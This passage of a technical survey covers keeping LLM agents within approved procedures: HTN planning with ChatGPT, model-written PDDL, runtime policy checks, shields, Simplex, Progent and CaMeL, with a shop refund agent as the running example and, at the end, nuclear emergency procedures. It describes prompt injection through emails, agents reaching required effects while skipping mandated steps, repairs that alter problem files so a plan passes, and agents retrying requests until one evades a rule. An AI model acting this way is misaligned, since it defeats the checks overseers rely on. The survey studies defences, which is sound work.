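Suppose the planner has to send a parcel to another city. It has methods for the truck journeys at either end but none for the flight between them. It sends ChatGPT the task, including its preconditions (the parcel is at an airport) and its effect (the parcel is at the other airport), along with the predicted state and a description of every action. ChatGPT replies with a breakdown in prose, and the planner prompts it again to restate the answer using only the names of real actions. The planner then tests those actions one at a time against its predicted state, as it would test steps from a hand-written method.

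Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call the `check` step a *verifier task*. It is an imaginary action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the task's declared effects. If the parcel isn't at the second airport when the planner reaches the check, the precondition fails and the search abandons that branch.

ChatHTN is therefore sound even though ChatGPT is often wrong. The planner can only add an action whose preconditions hold, so every plan it returns can run. It can only move on from a task once the task's effects hold, so the plan achieves every task on the list in order. This holds wherever the steps came from, but as with SHOP, it requires the action descriptions to be correct.

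Verifier tasks also repair a weakness in SHOP, which does not define success by a separate goal. A "get approval" method with no step for asking anyone would pass in SHOP, but it would fail here because no approval would be on record afterwards. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues first expected to need the checks only after ChatGPT's suggestions. They found that ChatGPT's steps could leave the world in a state that correct hand-written methods didn't handle, so they put a check after every task breakdown.

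The researchers tested ChatHTN on one problem in each of three areas: deliveries, a household robot, and a drone that rescues survivors. With the full library, the planner solved each problem without calling ChatGPT. When they removed a fact that made the problem solvable, ChatGPT still suggested steps, but the checks rejected them and the planner returned no plan. They then removed one method at a time, or all the methods for one task, and allowed up to five attempts because ChatGPT's answers varied. The planner found a plan in each of the roughly 40 cases, usually on the first attempt. It had the most difficulty when methods for the top-level delivery task were missing, and then needed up to five attempts. In several cases the planner did not need ChatGPT, because the missing method only covered a special case, such as a parcel that had already arrived.

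These tests are small and use GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model. They mostly illustrate the soundness argument, which holds for any model. ChatHTN isn't complete, because ChatGPT may never suggest a working sequence. Some of ChatGPT's suggestions also made the planner loop endlessly, so the program stops exploring a branch when the same task comes up again in the same state.

### Right results by the wrong means

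A verifier task tests what a sequence of actions achieves, not whether people would approve of it, and the refund library shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose the shop deletes its method for handling a return and declares that the task's effect is "money returned". For the jacket at 140, ChatGPT might suggest finding the order, checking identity, asking the manager and issuing the refund. Every precondition holds, the money goes back, and the verifier task passes. But nobody has inspected the jacket, because only the deleted method required an inspection. A suggestion that gave the customer both store credit and a refund would also pass.

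The weekend case is worse, because the full library is still in place. No manager is on duty, so the planner finds no usable method for getting approval. SHOP would backtrack and offer store credit, but ChatHTN consults ChatGPT as soon as the methods for one task run out, before revisiting any earlier choice. ChatGPT can suggest asking the manager, since the tool for doing so requires only an order on record, and the world model predicts that an approval will follow. The check passes and the planner adds the refund. The planner never considers store credit, the approved alternative, and it doesn't enforce the condition that a manager must be on duty, because that condition belonged to the method.

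When the model improvises, ChatHTN still enforces a rule that is a precondition of an action, but may not enforce one that exists only in a method. A shop could therefore move important requirements into the actions, for example by making "item inspected" a precondition of every refund. It could also rule out the double payment by adding "no credit issued" to the declared effects of a refund task.

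A simpler change is to consult the model only after the whole library has failed, and to send its suggestion to a person instead of adding it to the plan. This gives up some of the convenience Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wanted. They were trying to spare people the work of writing a complete library, so any sequence with the right result was useful. But a company may have left a gap in its playbook deliberately.

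### Turning the model's answers into methods

ChatHTN forgets each answer after using it, so it may ask the same question about every parcel. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, added a learner that turns a successful answer into a new method. It replaces particular names with variables and then works out when the same steps would succeed again. To do this, it starts from the task's effects and goes backwards through the actions, a technique called *goal regression*. If $g_i$ is the set of facts that must hold after action $a_i$, then the facts that must hold before it are

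$$g_{i-1} = (g_i \setminus \mathrm{add}(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a_i)$$

Suppose ChatGPT settled the return of the 140 jacket by asking the manager and then issuing a refund. The learner would start with "money returned". The refund supplies that fact and needs an order on record, a confirmed identity and an approval. Asking the manager supplies the approval and needs only the order. The new method therefore reads: *to settle a return when the order is on record and the identity is confirmed, ask the manager, then refund.*

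This method is correct in that it will always reach the declared effect if the world model is right. But it requires asking a manager about a 60 item for no reason, and its conditions don't include whether a manager is on duty or whether the customer wanted money. Learning turns ChatGPT's improvisation, which would otherwise affect one customer, into a standing procedure that nobody has approved.

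On delivery and rescue problems with one method missing, learning reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT and solved at least as many problems. Some of the extra successes came from making fewer calls, since each call could return a wrong answer. Success rates were low when the missing method was the one for the whole task, because ChatGPT then had to write the entire plan, which ran from about 20 to over 70 actions. The learned methods were also quite specific to the examples they came from, so a rescue of two survivors produced a method for rescuing exactly two.

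A later version lets the model's breakdowns include larger tasks as well as single actions. In *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026) also added practice exercises for the planner before the test. A language model solves small random problems, and a program simulates each solution and discards those that fail. The program then cuts the remaining solutions into exercises and presents the simplest tasks first, so that the planner already has methods for the parts of a larger task when it reaches that task.

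The practice problems had 32 to 54 facts in their starting states, and the largest test problems had up to 2,082. Without practice, the planner used up its limit of 30 prompts and failed on the medium and large problems in two of four test areas. The model's suggestions usually made sense for the current task but sometimes led to a dead end much later. The planner then had to back up one step at a time, prompting the model again at each step, because it had no way to identify which suggestion had caused the dead end. After practice, the planner already had most of the methods it needed. When a person chose the exercises, it needed no model calls during the test.

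Practising beforehand also lets a company read the new methods and delete the bad ones before they are used, an advantage Xu and Muñoz-Avila did not set out to test. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) similarly argues for explicit procedures because people can inspect and change them, whereas training a model on the same knowledge hides it in the model's weights.

Other systems revise their procedures continually. In *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares failed runs with successful ones and edits a graph of procedures. The system consistently outperformed those that only store memories of past runs. It keeps an edit if performance on a separate set of tasks stays the same or improves. However, an edit that dropped the inspection of returned goods would probably pass this test, since it would make refunds quicker and no less successful.

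Learned procedures also don't suit every task. *ProPlay* (2026) found that they helped with simulated science experiments that had a clear sequence of stages. On electrical circuit assembly tasks, the agent succeeded 0% of the time, probably because the right order of actions depended on where each part was.

### Letting the model write the planning problem

The model can also write the input for a conventional planner, which then does all the planning. The usual format is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the possible actions, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

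This approach became popular when language models planned badly. In LLM+P, a 2023 system, the model translated a problem description into PDDL and a classical planner solved the problem. A year later, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a general design based on the view that language models can't plan reliably by themselves and need formal verifiers. That view is now out of date for the strongest models, but newer systems still use the cycle of drafting, checking and repairing.

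Writing a correct task network from scratch was very hard for earlier models. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) gave 2,270 planning tasks in plain English to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model had one attempt at each task as an ordinary planning problem and one with methods.

| Result | Ordinary problem | With methods |
|---|---|---|
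| A program could read the model's output | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| The planner could load the problem | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| The planner found a plan | 17.7% | 0.75% |

The descriptions listed the actions but gave no breakdowns, so the model had to invent the methods. Most failures in both versions were formatting errors, which a repair loop might well fix. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, tested such a loop on the same benchmark, though only for ordinary problems. A planner and a validator check the draft for errors, and a controlling model picks one of 21 specialised repair programs to run next. The success rate was 91.6% with GPT-5-mini as the controlling model and 97.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. A small model trained on successful repairs reached 94.9% and cost far less to run.

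However, these percentages measure whether the plan solves the final problem file, which the system wrote and may have rewritten several times. One of the repair programs adds facts that seem to be missing from the starting state, and another removes facts to make the search easier. In the shop, a repair that added "manager's approval on record" would allow a valid plan for a refund that had been impossible.

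Puerta-Merino and colleagues describe the same difficulty. In one of their examples, a method for moving a block to the table left out the step of lifting the block off the stack, and the planner still returned a plan. Comparing the plan with a reference solution can't reliably detect such errors, because a correct problem file can produce a different plan and a wrong one can produce the same plan by chance. A verifier task would catch the missing step, but only if someone had declared the right effect.

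The risk is smaller if people write the actions and the model translates only the goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on instructions from video game testers. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. A shop could approve its action descriptions once and let the model turn each complaint into a goal. At 96% accuracy, about one goal in 25 would still be wrong, but the resulting plan would still have to satisfy the preconditions of its actions.

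Methods in ordinary language avoid the format problem. Hsiao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem description and two example entries, and asked it to write task networks for ProcLLM. On the block-stacking and unit-movement problems, the agent generally did better with these networks than with none, but results were mixed compared with hand-written networks, which tended to be more specific. ProcLLM never tests its methods formally, so a vague or faulty method produces no error message and can be detected only from the agent's results.

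A model can also write the subgoals and leave the individual actions to search. In *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally*, Kumar, Khatri and Karande (2026) tested this on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Subgoals alone solved 24% of the tasks, Monte Carlo tree search alone solved 28%, and the two together solved 65%. Subgoals help because they shorten each search. With ten actions available at every step, there are $10^{12}$ possible sequences of 12 actions, but splitting them into four subgoals of three steps each leaves only $4 \times 10^3$. This reduction helps only if the subgoals are right, since the search looks for the best way to reach each one and doesn't change the subgoals themselves.

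### How well current models plan unaided

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks in PDDL. The models had no tools, and a validator checked every plan. The tasks covered eight areas, including deliveries, lifts and sliding-box puzzles. Some had up to 477 blocks or plans of more than 1,000 steps. A second version of the tasks replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The table includes results they added in 2026.

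| Model or planner | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (widely used planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner, 2023) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any classical planner, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and probably do better. In four of the eight areas, Gemini often recognised the original puzzle despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped there. But it lost only seven tasks in the other four areas, where it did not recognise the puzzle.

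The models did much better in some areas than in others. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in one area with a repetitive pattern of actions, but only 16 of 45 in an area about planetary rovers, where the classical planners solved 28 to 34. The models also used far more computing power. They run on large clusters of specialised chips, while a classical planner needs one processor core and often finishes within seconds.

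The refund agent's plans have about five steps, so a current model is very unlikely to need help finding one. It may need help recognising that there is no acceptable plan, which is when the agent should escalate. Corrêa and colleagues counted valid plans, so their scores don't measure this ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring it in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single actions, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change, but hardly improved answers about which facts or actions could ever become possible. The models tested had at most 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. For a problem as small as a refund, a planner can try every permitted sequence of actions and report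 when none works.

It is unclear whether task networks still raise the success rate of the best models. Hsiao and colleagues tested only GPT-oss and Nemotron, and part of the benefit came from getting a model out of a loop that a stronger model might never enter. Qi and colleagues got mixed results with program-run agents, which suggests that the answer depends on the task. Any gain will probably shrink as models get better at planning.

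Better planning doesn't remove the need for approved methods, because a valid plan can still skip the inspection. But a model that plans better could write the whole plan, with a program accepting it only if the approved methods could have produced it. For the refund library, the program would compare the plan with three permitted sequences and check the conditions attached to each. A larger library would require a search to check whether the plan fits, but the program would still detect any step the model added or left out.

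## Checking each action before it runs

The agent might not carry out the plan accepted for the 140 jacket, so the combined loop runs a check just before each tool call. The check is code, and nothing a customer writes can change how it works.

### A trigger, a condition and a response

The simplest check looks at one call at a time. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such checks, in which each rule has a triggering event, some conditions and a response. The shop's approval rule would look roughly like this:

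```
rule @large_refund
trigger refund
check
    amount_above_100
    !manager_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the rule applies only if both conditions hold. Someone writes each condition as a short Python function. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model to reconsider. The last option is the weakest because the outcome depends on the model again.

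Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and a self-driving car. They gave the coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which fits these counts if we exclude two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the bug in question. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

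Without rules, the household robot carried out up to 79% of dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule about what the robot may pour liquid onto covered 96 dangerous tasks. The car obeyed the law in all eight driving scenarios. Testing the conditions took one to three milliseconds, while a typical run of the coding agent or the robot took 10 to 25 seconds.

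These block rates are probably higher than a shop would see, because the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. They also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules from a tenth of the examples. Those rules caught 87% of the risky programs among the rest, but one rule for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that checks can also raise task success on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools will cancel a booking even when the policy forbids it, and 78% of the agent's failures left the database wrong without any error message. A wrong cancellation makes the task fail, but if a check blocks it, the agent can still do something else. Four checks that compared each call with the database raised GPT-4o mini's success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition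 with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though this result is less certain because it is based on only five runs per task.

Nearly all the gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so a shop should measure each check's false alarms separately. Reddy and colleagues also found that checks add little when the tools already reject forbidden calls.

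### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A check on a single call works if the shop's records contain every fact the rule needs, but some rules depend on facts that aren't recorded. For example, the approval rule applies to refunds above 100, so refunds of 100 and 40 on the same order would both pass. To stop the second one, the check has to track how much the agent has already refunded.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with files. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website. It then copies a confidential inventory into the report and sends the same upload command again. A check that looks only at the command must treat both uploads alike. The Tether system labels the inventory as sensitive and passes the label to any file that receives data from it, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second.

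*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that Amazon's Cedar language keeps no such history. Rules about the order of steps therefore need an addition such as AWS's temporal policies.

A common way to store the history is a *state machine*, which has a fixed set of states and a table of the events that lead from one to another. This one covers the 140 jacket:

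| State | Identity check succeeds | Manager approves | Agent requests refund of 140 | Agent requests store credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Go to Identified | Go to Approved | Block | Block |
| Identified | Stay | Go to Ready | Block | Allow, go to Paid |
| Approved | Go to Ready | Stay | Block | Block |
| Ready | Stay | Stay | Allow, go to Paid | Allow, go to Paid |
| Paid | Stay | Stay | Block | Block |

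All other events, such as an inspection or a refusal by the manager, leave the state unchanged. The last row limits each order to one payment, which is a new rule for the shop.

Suppose the agent finds the order, checks the customer's identity, asks the manager for approval and requests the refund. If the identity check succeeds and the manager approves, the machine goes from New to Identified to Ready, allows the refund and ends in Paid. If the agent skips the identity check, the manager's approval takes the machine from New to Approved. The machine then blocks the refund and stays in Approved, so the agent can still check the customer's identity and request the refund again.

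The machine changes state when a tool reports a result, not when the agent calls the tool. Otherwise an agent could unlock a payment by running an identity check that the customer fails. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly lets its rules refer only to the results of earlier calls.

These machines can stay small. *Agentproof* (2026) turns each ordering rule into a machine of two or three states. Ten three-state machines running side by side have 30 states, while a single machine combining them could need $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

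Tether checks what a command does before letting it take effect. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back outgoing network requests, and records which files the command reads and writes. If the policy permits everything the command did or tried to do, Tether keeps the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them. In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, it stopped all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. Some false alarms came from text searches that happened to open secret files. The tests covered only runs in which Tether could trace every action, so they left out runs with background processes or database queries.

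Sistla and colleagues also tested a language model as the monitor on the same runs, with Claude Code's Auto Mode running Claude Sonnet 5. It caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. Given Tether's policy in writing, it wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but caught only 89.2% of the harmful ones. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) likewise found that a carefully written state machine gives weak protection if the language model decides whether its conditions hold.

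Policy checks also work better when combined with ordinary computer security. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's commands ran directly and 7.7% of the time with the full set of defences. Removing the operating system's sandbox, which limits what any program can access, raised the rate to 30.8%.

### Shields: blocking an action before it is too late

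The refund machine blocks an action that would break a rule immediately, but an action can also make a later violation unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge, even though driving on breaks no rule yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain a *shield*, which allows an action only if the agent can still keep the rule whatever happens next.

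Suppose the shop applies its limit of 100 to the total refunded on an order and adds a rule that no order may be part-refunded at closing time. A customer wants the full 140 in money and won't accept credit. Paying 100 now breaks neither rule, but the manager may refuse the other 40. The shield finds this problem by working backwards from the forbidden state:

1. It is closing time and the order is part-refunded. The rule forbids this state.
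2. The order is part-refunded and the manager has refused the rest. No action leads anywhere except to state 1, so this state is unsafe too.
3. The order is part-refunded and nobody has asked the manager. Asking may lead to state 2, and not asking leads to state 1, so this state is also unsafe.
4. The agent has paid nothing and nobody has asked the manager. Paying 100 leads to state 3, so the shield blocks it. Asking the manager first is safe, because after a refusal the order is still unpaid.

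In general, let $F$ be the set of states that break no rule, and let $N(s,a)$ be the set of all states that might follow action $a$ in state $s$. The calculation starts with $W_0 = F$ and repeatedly removes states that have no safe action:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k \mid N(s,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

With finitely many states, the set eventually stops shrinking. In the remaining set, $W$, the agent can keep the rule forever. The shield then allows

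$$A_W(s) = \{\, a \mid N(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}$$

Unlike IndiGolog's look-ahead test, a shield needs an acceptable continuation after every possible result.

A shield therefore needs a different world model from the refund agent's table of tools, which lists one effect per tool. For "ask manager", the shield's model has to include approval, refusal and no answer. It doesn't need their probabilities, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule.

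Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The controller opens and closes an inlet valve, and must leave it in each position for at least three seconds. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second whether it is open or closed. After the valve opens, the level can rise by $3 \times 2 = 6$ litres before the controller may close it, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the level can fall by $3 \times 1 = 3$ litres before the controller may reopen it, so the shield forbids closing it when the level is below 4 litres. The calculation requires only the ranges of the flows. A learning program can work out how to save energy within these limits.

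The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment can do. However, including too many possibilities can make the shield block useful actions. If the shop's model allowed for the identity check accepting the wrong person at any time, and a rule forbade paying the wrong person, the shield would block every payment as unsafe.

Designers can put a shield before the agent's choice, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. These are the second and fifth steps of the combined loop. In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank, shielded learners never broke the safety rules, did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports the same safety result for agents that, like the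 refund agent, see only part of the state.

Newer tools make shields easier to build, at least for simulations. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates the model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield before training starts. No such simulation exists for a shop's customers and managers, so a person would have to list the possible results of each tool the agent can use, which is manageable for six tools.

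### Simplex: keeping a simple controller in reserve

A shield is hard to compute when the model has many states. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, avoids the full calculation by building on a simple controller that engineers can verify. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, though nobody can fully verify it. A switch monitors the system's state and gives control to the simple controller when necessary.

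Engineers first work out the set $R$ of states from which the simple controller is guaranteed to keep the system safe. The complex controller may take action $a$ only if $N(s,a) \subseteq R$. $R$ can't be larger than $W$, because $W$ includes every state from which there is some way to stay safe. Simplex may therefore intervene where a shield would not, but engineers need to analyse only one simple controller.

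For the refund agent, the complex controller would be the language model with its planner. The simple controller could be a fixed script that makes no further payments, saves the record and puts the case in a person's queue. This script is safe as long as the agent has paid nothing, but not for a part-refunded order just before closing time, so the switch to the script has to happen before the first part payment.

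### Permissions that change with the task

The shop's rules are the same for every return, but a general office assistant needs different permissions for different tasks. It has to send an email when asked to write to a colleague, but probably shouldn't send any when asked to summarize the inbox. One of the emails in the inbox might contain a *prompt injection*, which is text in outside data that the model mistakes for an instruction.

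*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives each task its own policy, a set of rules that allow or forbid a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a particular recipient. Rules that forbid take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

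Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A logic solver tests whether a proposed policy $P'$ satisfies

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but one that would allow even one new call needs approval. For example, once the refund agent has found the order, the system could limit refunds to that order without asking anyone. If a customer's email then led the model to propose allowing refunds on a second order, that change would have to wait for approval.

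On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task success. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The system approved every new permission automatically in these tests, so the results reflect how well the model wrote its policies rather than what the solver guarantees. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the changes added permissions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

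Policies written by a model aren't an approved playbook, but Progent can also apply fixed policies written by people, and the model's policy can't allow anything they forbid. A shop could write its refund rules as fixed policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of Progent, objects that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies. The same objection applies to every check in this section.

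### Fixing the steps before reading outside data

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, reduces the influence of outside data by writing the plan first. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged* language model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
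3. When a step involves reading outside text, a *quarantined* model with no tools extracts the value the plan needs, such as an order number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

An email that claims the customer's identity is already confirmed can't remove the identity check from the plan, because the privileged model never reads the email. The email can still supply a false value, such as someone else's bank account number, so a policy could use the labels to require that the number come from the shop's own records.

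*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, explains that outside data can also affect which planned branch runs but cannot add new branches. A shop would so have to approve every branch as if a dishonest customer could choose it. It would also have to treat the customer's messages as outside data and take the trusted request from its own instructions, since CaMeL assumes that whoever makes the request is honest.

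This design gives up some flexibility. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that a plan written in advance can't use information that appears only during the task, unless the system allows some replanning or feedback. Long tasks also need much larger plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan for operating a computer, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

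The effect on task success is hard to determine. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, it completed 49. An undefended agent would also have failed some of the rest. In 22 cases, for example, the plans didn't do what the user wanted. The failures most clearly caused by security are the 17 harmless tasks that both CaMeL and the team's own extension of it blocked.

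That extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a state machine and uses a *model checker*, a program that examines every possible path, to look for violations of ordering rules. If it finds one, it sends the path that breaks the rule back to the privileged model for repair. Unlike TLPLAN's progression, this also works well for obligations, such as closing every incident ticket the agent opens, because the model checker can find a path that leaves a ticket open.

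In a security-office scenario, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had expected this, because they chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. Even when the plan has been checked, the calls still need checking, because some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, are available only at runtime.

### What happens after a refusal

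Blocking an action leaves the customer's case unfinished. The system then has to let the model try again, make a new plan, take a safe default action or escalate.

Most systems for LLM agents tell the model why an action was refused. This works well when the agent has skipped a step, since a reason such as "identity not confirmed" identifies the missing step. But it often isn't enough. On the airline tasks where a check by Reddy and colleagues blocked an action, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two thirds of runs still failed. If no permitted action can solve the case, more attempts only waste time, and the agent may keep changing its request until it finds a harmful one that breaks no rule. Limiting the number of attempts reduces both problems.

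When the runtime check refuses an action, the system should read the records again before it replans. The planner has already tested each action's preconditions, so a refusal probably means that the planner and the check used different facts, and that the system's world model may be wrong. A new search from the same facts would return the same plan. Replanning also comes too late after an irreversible step. Failures inside a step should be visible too. *SPA* (2026), another system that plans first, instructs its quarantined model to report a failure explicitly when it can't complete a step, which is safer than letting the plan continue with a guess.

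A safe default needs no further decision from the model. A shield can run the first safe action from a list the agent has ranked, or choose a safe action itself if none on the list qualifies. Stopping can do harm, though people often assume it is the safe default. If the tank's controller does nothing, the tank eventually runs dry or overflows, depending on the position of the valve. In one violation in the AgentSpec driving tests, a car had stopped in the fast lane because of an obstacle. The collision rule that o1 wrote made the car stop suddenly for anything within five metres, which could cause an accident in traffic. In office work, an agent that stops halfway through changing a flight may leave the customer with no booking.

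Escalation works only if the case can wait. The customer with the jacket can wait until Monday as long as the agent has paid nothing, but a car in the fast lane can't wait for a person to answer. Tallam and Miller warn that users who get too many requests begin to approve warnings without reading them, and suggest asking only about riskier actions. The approval also has to come from someone independent. According to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, approval loses its value when agents can route their requests through one another.

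The check itself can also crash. Reddy and colleagues let the call run when this happens, so that faulty checks don't block legitimate work. For a refund, blocking the call would be better, because the shop can still pay later but may not recover a mistaken refund. For a command to brake a car, blocking the call could be more dangerous than letting it run.

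## Earlier systems in which scripts guided people and machines

Checking actions against rules can block violations, but it doesn't show whether the rules suit the case. Engineers faced this problem well before LLM agents existed. Nuclear plants gave their operators written emergency procedures, and companies built programs that selected the next test for technicians to run. Researchers working for the US military let one person direct several unmanned vehicles by calling prepared "plays". Studies of these systems examined how people worked with a script and, in some cases, what they did when it stopped fitting the situation.

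### Emergency procedures in nuclear plants

When an emergency shuts down a reactor in the United States, the operators must follow emergency operating procedures step by step. The procedures specify which readings to check, how to interpret them, what action to take and when to switch to another procedure. They amount to a flow graph executed by people rather than by a program.

People disagreed about how much thinking this left to the operators. Some thought operators only had to understand each step, find the right instrument and operate the right control. Others thought they still had to diagnose the fault and plan a response, because some situations would fall outside the procedures. The answer affects how plants should train operators and what their displays need to show, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioned a study. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation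 of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, observed crews in training simulators at two plants.

Up to 11 crews from each plant went through two emergencies, for 38 runs in total. Each crew had four or five members, including a shift supervisor and a technical adviser. The researchers filmed the runs and looked for actions the crews took that were not in any step.

The first emergency was a leak from the reactor's cooling system into the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after a shutdown. At one plant the leak led to a burst pipe in another building, and at the other the water then leaked into a third system. In the second emergency, each plant lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor while a relief valve was leaking. Crews got the water supply back at only one of the two plants.

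Roth and colleagues identified six kinds of situation that the procedures did not fully cover. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for the refund agent.

| In the simulator | In the shop |
|---|---|
| A step told the crew to find and isolate a leak, but not how | A step says "resolve the complaint" |
| The right procedure existed, but the steps did not lead to it | A method for recalled products exists, but no other method calls it |
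| A reading could come from the crew's own actions or from a fault | An order shows a payment that may be the agent's own or a fraud |
| A step was wrong in the circumstances | After an interruption, the script cancels a valid approval |
| The path through the procedures was not getting anywhere | The script keeps returning to the identity check |
| Two safety goals conflicted | A quick refund would help the customer, but the item may be stolen |

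The leak required the most investigation. At one plant, the only guidance in the procedures was to find the leak. The other plant had a procedure for this type of leak, but crews could not always reach it by following the steps, and it did not cover the second leak into the third system. Most crews looked for the sources of the leaks using plant diagrams and alarm printouts, which were not part of the procedures. They also knew they had to move on quickly to the procedure for cooling and depressurising the reactor, so they had to divide their attention between the leak and the steps. Some crews noticed that they were going through the steps in a loop and found a faster path.

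A more serious conflict arose when crews restored the water supply. The rules then sent them back to the procedure they had been using when the supply failed, and following some of its steps would have made them lose the cooling again. Most crews saw this and skipped those steps. The procedure writers knew about the conflict. Their background document warns about it and leaves the decision to the operators' judgement. M-SHOP's technique of protecting facts that a later step needs could catch this kind of conflict automatically, but only if someone had listed the water supply as a fact to protect.

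The crews' judgement was not always good. Two crews at first blamed the symptoms of a leaking valve on the cooling they had started themselves, and decided against turning on a safety system. At the plant where the water never came back, a caution in the procedures let crews turn on this system early if conditions got worse. Doing so would have counteracted the leaking valve but might have delayed the recovery of cooling. Most crews did not realise that they had this choice, and few showed signs of weighing it. Most let conditions worsen until they reached a threshold that came with explicit instructions. The caution was perhaps easy to miss because the rest of the document consisted of orders.

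In each version of the two emergencies, at least one crew, or about one in ten, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and responding to it. We can't tell from the study how often real emergencies go beyond the procedures, because the researchers deliberately chose demanding ones. The study also had no crews working without procedures for comparison. Roth and colleagues credit the procedures with greatly reducing the need to invent a diagnosis and a response on the spot. Still, their results are strong evidence that operators need to do more than read and follow the procedures.

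Following a script also takes up attention. In an earlier, smaller study of the same type of leak, crews of training instructors did most of their diagnosis when the procedures demanded little of them. A computer simulation of an operator's reasoning, which the procedures did not restrict in the same way, detected disturbances sooner and traced their consequences more thoroughly than the crews did.

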